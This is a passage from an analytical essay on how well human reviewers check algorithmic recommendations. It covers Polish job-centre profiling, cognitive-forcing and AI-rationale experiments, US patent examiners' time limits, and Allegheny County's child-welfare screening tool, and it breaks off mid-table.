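According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of job programmes and denied them a right of appeal. Some complained under administrative law anyway, but the most immediate safeguard was the clerk, who could change the profile.

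Clerks reportedly did this in 0.58% of cases. The reasons they reportedly gave were lack of time and fear of their supervisors.

A rate of 0.58% is about one change in every 172 profiles. On its own, it could mean either that the software was accurate or that clerks missed most of its errors. If clerks caught 60% of the wrong profiles and never changed a correct one, only about 1% of profiles were wrong. If 10% of profiles were wrong, clerks corrected fewer than six in every hundred of the wrong ones.

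Other evidence favours the second explanation. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. Offices that thought the software was right 99% of the time would be unlikely to have answered this way. The clerks' reported reasons also support this explanation, because they concern the burden of changing a profile, and clerks who rarely found anything to change would not have needed such reasons.

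This still isn't proof, partly because it is hard to say what a wrong profile would be. A clerk can check whether an answer is true, but whether a single mother in a village belongs in profile III depends on what the profiles are for. A job centre could accept every score as accurate and still object to a scheme that withholds help from the people who find it hardest to get work. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, a later study of the Polish tool, describes it as only "supposedly neutral and purely technical". Clerks who believed it was neutral would have had one more reason not to change the profile.

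The override rate may also miss some disagreement. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who expected a bad result could have chosen a different obstacle from the 22 available. The records would then show that the clerk agreed with the computer. This would have been safer than an override for a clerk who was afraid of a supervisor.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling rules in the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The Tribunal ruled against the rules in June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), and job centres stopped using the tool in 2019. Poland ended profiling without settling whether the clerks' review had been useful.

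### Making agreement take some effort

An organisation that wants more disagreement can make disagreeing easier or agreeing harder. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a quick judgement and make themselves think again. Such measures are called cognitive forcing. When the quick judgement is to accept a machine's answer, the most obvious measure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

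Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI helped them, but the researchers made it give wrong answers a quarter of the time by having it miss the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

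The researchers compared six versions of the task, and each participant worked with up to two of them. One version had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of these added a warning when the AI was unsure. In the other three, which used cognitive forcing, people either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

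When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing and 49% for people without AI. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost.

Across all the questions, however, forcing made no real difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% with a plain explanation. These averages imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% correct instead of 72%). Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An immigration service that can remove somebody by mistake might accept it.

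The experiment is weaker evidence for judging first than its reputation suggests, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Waiting half a minute may have worked as well as committing to an answer first. People also tended to like and trust a design more when they did worse with it on cases the AI got wrong, so an office that chose its software by staff survey could easily choose badly. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort raised their share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

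Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of this. They had no backlog, and no supervisor to annoy.

### Doctors who judged first

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a more demanding test by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants heard beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

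In fact, the researchers had set the AI's answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and recorded a judgement first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer.

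As the AI deteriorated, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% correct, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial judgements had not become significantly less accurate, but they were giving up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

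The participants' confidence in their first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. This seems plausible, because a recorded judgement gives the reviewer something to compare with the machine's answer, but the reviewer must still decide which is wrong, and a reputation for accuracy can sway that decision. The decision was easier in the meal experiment, where the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a doubtful participant could look at the plate and see what was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal and pictures of the sound.

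The gap between 52% and 65% is weak evidence, because each group had only 24 people and the mismatched pictures may have confused them in ways a failing AI normally wouldn't. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, and few real systems go from 90% to zero in 40 cases. The trial still shows that judging first can't be relied on to protect a reviewer from a failing machine.

Recording doctors' first judgements before they see the AI's answers may still protect the organisation. Suppose that doctors on their own are right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, their first judgements will match its answers in 74% of cases. The match rate falls to 56% if the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, and to 20% if the AI gets everything wrong. A hospital that compared the two sets of answers every week would notice a failure that most of the doctors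 had missed. Comparing the AI's answers with the doctors' final ones would show the failure less clearly, because the doctors have already moved those towards the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions at scale.

### Rationales that persuade

Another popular remedy is to have the machine give its reasons, so that the reviewer has something to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts connected with the programme and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. They decided which entries met the minimum standard for the next round.

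The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to work without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Because GPT-4 wrote the rationales, the experiment doesn't test whether reviewers become more careful when they have to write reasons themselves, as the Home Office asks officials to do when they reject a recommendation.

Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale to GPT-4's recommendation to fail an entry made no difference when the criterion was factual, but when it was a matter of opinion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This is unfortunate because reviewers can look up facts, but on matters of opinion they can contribute only an independent view.

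In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked around more when the AI had failed an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override its decision, especially if they had a rationale to read. This result is more hopeful, but they may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so it doesn't show that more engagement would produce more overrides.

Lane and Boussioux's 2025 working paper, a later analysis of 3,002 screening decisions, put the effect of AI help on agreement at 19 percentage points. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. The versions differ slightly on whether rationales do harm. In the conference paper, both groups with AI did better than unaided evaluators. In the 2026 version, as described in Wright's *AI explanations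 may do more harm than good* (2026), recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, because evaluators then rejected too many entries that an expert panel wanted to keep. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software vendor's summary. "Quality" here means agreement with those four people, who could also be wrong on matters of opinion.

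Similar results have come from other tasks. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that AI-written explanations made people rely on predictions somewhat more but left their accuracy about the same, however persuasive the text was. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several explanation formats and found that only the one giving arguments both for and against the AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument against the answer gives reviewers a place to start checking it, whereas a one-sided rationale mostly hands them a reason to agree.

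### Four ways to even the costs

In this invented example, a reviewer gets 100 recommendations in a six-hour day and rejects five. Writing a reason takes two minutes, recording a first judgement 15 seconds, and getting a colleague's second opinion ten minutes. The remedies then compare as follows.

| Rule | Extra time per day | Tested in these experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for rejections only (the present Home Office rule) | 10 minutes | No |
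| Reasons for both choices | 200 minutes | No |
| Reasons for a random tenth of cases | 20 minutes | No |
| Judgement first | 25 minutes, plus reading the file | Yes, with mixed results |
| One-click second opinion on five cases | 50 minutes of a colleague's time | No |

Requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree is the simplest way to treat both choices equally, but in this example it leaves them 96 seconds per case for everything else, including reading. They would soon be pasting in the same sentence each time. The rule makes more sense where decisions are few and serious, and removing someone from the country is surely serious enough.

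With random sampling, officials must give a reason in one case out of ten, whether they accept or reject the recommendation. The request has to come after the decision, since otherwise officials would know which files to read. Accepting and rejecting then take the same 12 seconds of writing on average. But an official who hasn't read the file can still go back and read it when asked for a reason. If reading takes ten minutes, deciding every case unread and then reading only the sampled files takes an average of one minute of reading per case, so officials still save time by skipping. Someone must therefore read the reasons and check whether the file was open before the decision. The Home Office could run such a sample and still ask for a quick tick-box reason for every rejected recommendation, which would give its developers most of the information they need.

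Recording a judgement first takes little time, but the reading it depends on takes a lot, and a reviewer who has no time to read will enter a guess. Given the heart-sound trial, first judgements are probably best used to monitor the machine and to find cases where it and the reviewer disagree. An organisation could send those cases to a second person, who would see both answers without being told which came from the machine. This would keep the machine's reputation from influencing the comparison, though the method needs its own trial.

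A button that sends a case for a second opinion would help reviewers who have a doubt but can't yet defend it in writing. The case should probably go to a colleague rather than the supervisor, because a clerk who fears the supervisor won't click. The button won't help reviewers who never look closely enough to have a doubt.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers want such a route. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed a chatbot's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. After two months the researchers made six changes, including buttons to save a conversation and to share it with the other tutors. One tutor valued the save button for keeping difficult conversations to discuss with colleagues or teaching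 assistants. Before the share button existed, tutors had been swapping anonymised examples in private chats.

The tutors also liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, because it made a boring job less repetitive. A job centre could hardly use such a filter, because the dull cases would go unread. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and they had only about three weeks with the new features.

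Some of the tutors' complaints had little to do with the interface. They couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, although the researchers did revise the chatbot's instructions once in response. They also contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and seen it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing standard, and that somebody in charge has to decide how the chatbot should behave. A Polish clerk also needs a standard, even with plenty of time and a friendly supervisor. The clerk has to know what would make a profile wrong in order to give a reason for changing it, or to choose one before the computer does.

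## Patent examiners and the hours allowed per application

Unlike the Polish clerks, patent examiners have a legal standard for what makes a result wrong, but their time is limited. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allots hours to each application and allots fewer when it promotes an examiner, so researchers have been able to measure how the same person's decisions change with less time. These examiners were reading applications from inventors and their lawyers, not checking an algorithm, so the findings concern human examination in general. They are still relevant to reviewing software's recommendations, because an examiner, like a reviewer of those recommendations, chooses between an answer that needs a written argument and one that doesn't.

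### Why granting is easier

An application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent's owner could stop others from doing. A supervisor assigns it, usually at random, to one of the eight to fifteen examiners in a unit that covers the technology. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting the claims. The applicant can amend them or argue back, after which the examiner allows the patent or issues a final rejection. An examiner spends 19 hours on all this, on average, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

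Some grounds for rejection, such as a failure to explain the invention properly, need no search. To reject a claim as not new, the examiner must find a single earlier document that covers it. Rejecting a claim as obvious usually takes longest, because the examiner must find a document that covers part of the invention, look for others that supply the rest, and explain why a skilled person would have thought to combine them.

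The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner has to grant the patent unless they can find and argue a ground for refusal, even if they failed only because they ran out of time. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, adds that examiners must write up their reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing it, which is the same imbalance as in the Home Office's tool. A rejected applicant can also refile as often as they like, so granting is the only sure way to close a file.

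The office measures output in credits called counts. Traditionally an examiner earned one count for the first letter and another when the case ended, either because the examiner allowed the patent or the applicant gave up. A final rejection earned nothing by itself until 2010, when the office began giving partial credit for it. Each examiner has a quota of counts, which managers monitor every two weeks, and the quota determines the hours per application. Examiners may spend longer on a hard case if they make up the time on others.

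The hours allowed per application depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. They have barely changed since 1976, except that the patent office added two hours to every application in 2010. An examiner of compound tools who spent a whole 80-hour fortnight examining would have to finish about four applications at grade GS-7 and nearly eight at GS-14. One examiner told consultants in 2010 that the allowance was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case".

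### The same examiner with fewer hours

Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would say little about time, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more lenient. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and used freedom-of-information requests to get staff rosters showing the grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners. In outline, they then estimated

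chance of a grant = examiner + year + pay grade + years of service

The first term accounts for each examiner's usual leniency, and the second for changes that affected the whole office in a given year. The pay-grade term then measures how an examiner's decisions changed on promotion. The researchers ran the calculation with and without years of service.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI inventions | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of service |
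|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Each promotion cuts the hours allowed per application by roughly a tenth, and from GS-7 to GS-14 they fall by almost half. Over the same range, an examiner's grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. The office as a whole granted 68% of applications. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 fields of technology studied separately, though in a few they dipped after the first promotion.

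Examiners also searched less and made fewer laborious objections, such as those for obviousness. About 55% of the prior art cited in granted patents came from examiners rather than applicants. That share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for years of service. Obviousness rejections fell by about 5 points as a share of all rejections. These changes are modest for someone who has lost half their hours, but the measures are crude. The data count a careful obviousness argument against every claim the same as a weak one against a single claim.

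### Whether the extra patents deserved refusal

A higher grant rate would be an improvement if hurried examiners were merely dropping bad objections. Nobody could check the legal validity of so many patents one by one, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at what happened to the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend considerably more on each application. Of 172,103 US patents whose applicants had also applied to both offices, 44% succeeded at both. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

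A small drop in the average success rate abroad can hide a much lower rate among the additional patents. Suppose examiners grant 100 patents when they have more time, half of which succeed abroad, and 128 when they have less, of which 43% succeed. Successes rise from 50 to about 55, so only about five of the 28 additional patents passed the stricter test abroad. These numbers are loosely based on the study's larger estimate of the rise in grants and are too rough to give a true failure rate. Refusal abroad also doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid. But it is hard to see why the average would fall if the extra time had only led to bad objections.

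### Experience, pay and supervision

Promotion changes more than the hours an examiner is allowed, and experience is the most obvious rival explanation. The blog Written Description (2014), discussing an early version of the study, pointed out that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that longer-serving examiners grant more patents. But when Frakes and Wasserman separated service from promotion, they found that grant rates rose by nearly 8 points in an examiner's first few years, levelled off, and then declined to their starting level by 14 years.

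They also tracked examiners within each grade. The grant rate jumped on promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed in the grade. After nine years at GS-14, it was more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. One reading is that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion cuts that time. The evidence is weaker for the lower grades, because few examiners stay in them for years.

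The same pattern is evidence against pay as the cause, because examiners keep getting raises within a grade while their grant rate falls. The office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for granting more patents, since those promoted fastest had lower underlying grant rates.

Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. A senior colleague must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but an examiner at the upper stage of GS-13 can sign first letters alone, and at GS-14 can sign everything. Most of the rise in grants came before either change (14.8 of the 18.6 points, or 6.6 of the 10.3 in the stricter estimate), but supervisors may have been relaxing informally all along. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was shirking would have no particular reason to neglect obviousness. This isn't convincing, because checking for obviousness takes the most work and is what a shirker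 would skip. Their better reply is that, for supervision to explain the results, supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again until the next one.

### The price of more time

Lemley accepts that the patent office grants many patents it shouldn't, but argues that giving examiners enough hours to prevent this would cost more than it is worth. By Lemley's count, at most about 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit, and Lemley estimates that perhaps 5% either lead to a lawsuit or earn royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. Most of the extra hours would therefore go into patents that nobody will use against anyone, which is why Lemley calls the office "rationally ignorant" of whether they are valid.

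Lemley estimated the effects of doubling the office's examination time from 18 hours to 36. The cost of pursuing an application, including lawyers' fees, would rise by half, and applicants would file a tenth fewer applications. They would spend $1.52 billion more a year. If the office then issued a tenth fewer patents, the $2.62 billion that companies spent each year on patent lawsuits and licensing would fall by $262 million. Even under the far more generous assumption that the extra hours would remove 46% of disputed patents, the share that courts struck down when they ruled on validity, the saving would be $1.21 billion, less than the extra amount applicants would spend.

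*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) replaced several of these guesses with estimates based on promotions and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Extra cost per year | $1.52 billion, including applicants' legal fees | $660 million in staff costs at the office |
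| Savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

The fall in patents corresponds to a 19-percentage-point drop in the grant rate, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Litigation falls by more than the number of patents, which suggests that the patents hurried examiners let through are unusually likely to end up in court, a question Lemley had left open.

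The result is less secure than the totals suggest because it depends on an expected saving in lawyers' fees. The $904 million consists of $491 million in court costs, $112 million in challenges before the office's own appeal board, and $301 million in lawyers' fees that applicants would save. Lemley expected those fees to rise. Frakes and Wasserman expect them to fall because GS-14 examiners had about half a round more correspondence with applicants per application than GS-7 examiners did. That is reasonable evidence, but when they compare their assumptions with Lemley's, they say they cautiously count this saving as zero. Doing so reduces the total savings to $603 million, $57 million less than the cost.

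Staff costs are uncertain too. In their main estimate, Frakes and Wasserman assume that an examiner costs the office 2.04 times their salary, including benefits, office space and management. In the *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, they also try a factor of 2.5, which would raise the estimate to about $810 million.

However, neither calculation counts the higher prices and blocked competitors that invalid patents can cause. The 2017 study estimated that doubling the hours would mean 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. At 40,000, preventing an average harm of about $1,400 per patent would make up the missing $57 million, and a single bad patent on a popular product could do far more damage than that. More time is therefore probably worthwhile, provided that the extra refusals are mostly correct.

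Courts are also a less dependable remedy than they would have to be for Lemley's argument to hold. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who found a "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a potential challenger. A company that gets a bad patent struck down pays for the lawsuit, while its competitors benefit for free. Many companies would rather buy a licence than challenge the patent, much as Cigna expected most patients not to appeal a denial.

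### Every application or the important ones

Lemley's proposal is also a way of selecting cases for close review. The office gives every application a quick look, and lawyers and experts spend hundreds or thousands of hours on the few patents that people fight over. This makes good use of expensive time, but the selection happens only after someone has been threatened with a lawsuit.

Giving extra time only to applications selected at the start could cost less than giving it to all of them, and the extra review would come before any court case. Suppose the office could pick out a tenth of applications that included half of those later disputed. Doubling the hours for that tenth would cost about $66 million. If savings in court and appeal-board costs were proportional to the share of disputed applications covered, they would be about $300 million. Doubling the hours for every application costs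 $660 million and saves $603 million on the same measure. Even a fairly poor method of selection might therefore be better than a uniform increase.

Drug patents are a promising place to try examining important applications more thoroughly. The Orange Book, the US drug regulator's register, lists the patents that cover approved medicines, and these are often worth litigating. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) argues that the patent office knows in advance that these patents are important, so it should examine them more thoroughly. In other fields, applicants may not know which inventions will matter, and Lemley notes that companies file broadly for this reason.

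Another clue is whether the applicant paid for faster examination. The office accepts up to 20,000 such requests a year, at about $4,800 each for a large company, according to Mondaq's *To Expedite Or Not To Expedite*. Someone who pays that much presumably thinks the patent is valuable. But if paying also brought closer scrutiny, applicants with weak claims would stop paying. A risk score, such as some breast-screening programmes use, is harder to avoid, but building one requires a record of past mistakes.

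### Limits on caseload

The count system sets a minimum amount of work that an examiner must finish, but no maximum. A caseload limit would instead cap the number of applications per examiner so that each application gets a minimum amount of time. Such a cap can allow for difficulty, as the existing schedule already does by giving an AI invention more than twice as long as a compound tool. Leaving the hours unrevised is risky, however, because the prior art that an examiner might have to search has grown enormously since 1976.

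A cap requires either more money or accepting a backlog, because a fixed budget covers half as many applications if each gets twice the hours. Frakes and Wasserman cite one estimate that an extra year's wait for patents costs close to $12 billion worldwide, so a cap without extra staff could easily do more harm than good.

Paying for the extra staff is also awkward, because applicants' fees fund the office, while much of the benefit of a correct refusal goes to competitors and customers, who pay it nothing. A Hamilton Project policy brief (2023) describes a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman to raise the examination fee and abolish the fee that applicants pay when a patent is issued, so that the office no longer earns more by granting patents. They would also limit repeat applications, which would free some hours without new staff.

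The same proposal would give most of the additional time to examiners in the higher grades. The office cuts examiners' hours per application as it promotes them because it assumes that experienced people work faster, and they probably do. But promotion also raises their grant rate, which wouldn't happen if the cuts only matched their greater speed.

However, more time doesn't guarantee more careful review. The study of drug patents found that examiners had been issuing cut-and-paste rejections, and warns against relying on extra hours alone to make their work thorough. A cap makes proper review possible, but managers would still have to read a sample of the results.

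### Higher targets and faster searches

Since 2025 the USPTO has moved towards less time per application. The number of applications waiting for a first decision had grown from 576,103 in fiscal 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, and the average wait for that decision had risen from 14.8 to 22.6 months. *PTA Keeps Score* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the office is supposed to send its first letter within 14 months and finish within three years, and that when it is late, the patent lasts correspondingly longer. By December 2025 the average extension was 296 days, up from about 120 in mid-2021. Granting a patent too easily triggers no comparable adjustment, which gives managers a reason to worry more about speed.

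Examiners must now meet 100% of their production goals instead of 95%, according to Mondaq's *What Do Policy Changes At The USPTO Mean For Patent Prosecution In 2026?* An examiner working at the old minimum had 20 hours for an application budgeted at 19, and now has 19. This cut is about half the size of the one that comes with a typical promotion. It might raise that examiner's grant rate by about one percentage point if the relationship Frakes and Wasserman measured still holds. Examiners who were already exceeding the target would see no change.

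The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the campaign in its November 2026 report *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. The backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications by August, but the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11% since January 2025. The backlog counts only applications that have had no first decision, so it can shrink while the rest of the process slows down.

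The office wants to get below 599,000, and GAO thinks it is unlikely to do so before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. Attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025 and was still 7.6% in August 2026. The people GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union and former officials, thought that the higher workload and reduced training could keep attrition high and harm the quality of examination. They are informed but have a stake in the matter, and GAO's published summary gives no measured fall in quality. Doubling examination time would take roughly twice as many examiners, which would be difficult for an office that is struggling to keep the ones it has.

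AI might save examiners some of the time they lack. The office has expanded its AI search tools, and in 2026 it asked suppliers about software that searches prior art by image, to "augment, rather than replace" its existing systems, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*. In October, acting patents commissioner Barry Schindler said that AI agents could shorten the process to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations", as Graham reports in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026). In The Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free Option* (2026), a lawyer doubts that the office will manage this in all cases, but expects first letters to arrive sooner and be better supported.

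There is no evidence yet on whether examiners spend the time they save on judgement or on more applications, but the production rules suggest the latter. The office raised its targets while it was expanding the search tools, and it now gives credit for only one applicant interview per round of examination unless a supervisor approves another. An examiner who used the saved time for the conversations that Schindler describes might get no credit for them.

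Faster searching may also increase the need for judgement. A tool that finds thirty relevant documents instead of ten gives the examiner more to read and more combinations to consider before deciding whether an invention was obvious. The office could test the effect of reducing examiners' hours by introducing a tool in several units, cutting the hours in only some of them, and comparing the units' obviousness rejections and how the same inventions fare in Europe and Japan. The rejections would be in the office's files within months, but the foreign results would take years.

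## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County and what call screeners can see

Extra time does little to help reviewers who have nothing to check a recommendation against. Call screeners at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, see a risk score for most families they consider. They also talk to the person who made the report and can look up the family's records. The county has let outside researchers watch this work and analyse its data, including data from almost a year and a half when a fault made some scores wrong.

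### From the phone call to the decision

The county gets about 15,000 calls of concern about children a year, according to the *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025) from its Department of Human Services (DHS). State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. Most calls are about possible neglect, and in those cases staff can usually choose whether to investigate. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) gave poor supervision, unsanitary housing, truancy and a parent's drug use as examples of possible neglect. An investigator visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers, and a court may eventually remove the child.

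Before Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, call screeners could search a large store of county records, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and managers couldn't tell whether screeners had consulted them (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20.

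The screener questions the caller, looks up the family and writes a report before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

The first version of the tool had two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report a child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used demographic details and records of child welfare, crime, public benefits and mental health or addiction treatment. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. Since 2018 the tool has predicted only foster care. It no longer uses public benefits records, and it now uses birth records and a broad category for the allegation.

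If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the first version of the screening tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff should investigate. A supervisor could set the label aside but had to document why. Supervisors already decided every case, so the rule made it more work to decide against investigating without adding a second opinion.

### What the screener knows

Above all, the screener knows what the caller said. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation at all, and the current one uses only its category, such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse".

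Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed screeners using what they had heard from callers. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect, and the score was a middling 11. The screener recommended an investigation because the family had young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems in addition to the drug allegation, and said that one or two of these alone wouldn't have been enough. In another case, the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating the family.

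*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples from the same office. One family's score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the score didn't account for. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. The records show the number of reports, but someone has to talk to the callers to suspect retaliation.

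### When the scores were wrong

From August 2016 to December 2017, a fault in the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero for some entries. As a result, screeners saw wrong scores for some families, though most were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the model gave when it was later rerun on corrected data. They excluded cases where the law or an open investigation had already settled the matter, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

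Screeners were clearly using the tool. After the county introduced it, they still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label. They did not follow the displayed scores blindly, or they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever their correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of them led the county to open a case and provide services, compared with 15% for the other families in that range.

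Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated these families about as often as families whose displayed score was correct. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families would have been investigated anyway, but the study doesn't show how many. Still, staff seem to have been better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at clearing families it had wrongly flagged. The label probably contributed, because it made clearing a family more work.

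Even so, supervisors declined to investigate a third of the cases with the label. Cheng and colleagues counted children instead of reports, used corrected scores, and found a rate of 21%. Both rates are far higher than the rate at which Polish job-centre clerks changed profiles.

The most likely explanation is that screeners could see what the tool had missed. When it counted a family's past contact with the agency as zero, the records still showed the true history, and the error didn't affect the caller's account. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary screeners' access to this information, so they offer it as an explanation rather than a finding, but Kawakami and colleagues later saw screeners cross-checking in this way. The staff of 2016 had also learned to read the records before the tool existed, which helped. Of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in 2021, four had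 never worked without the tool.

The study may make the screeners look better than they were. Some scores differed because the records had changed in the meantime, for instance when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered that information, the "correct" score would partly reflect the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the faulty zeros, which seems reasonable. Most of the errors were also small, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the tool failed as completely as the heart-sound AI did.

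### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Over half of the reports in the county involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else. The county then told the researchers that their data files and exclusions differed from its own, and sent new data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations. The table gives the new figures, with the original gap in the last column.

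| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Gap in the original paper |
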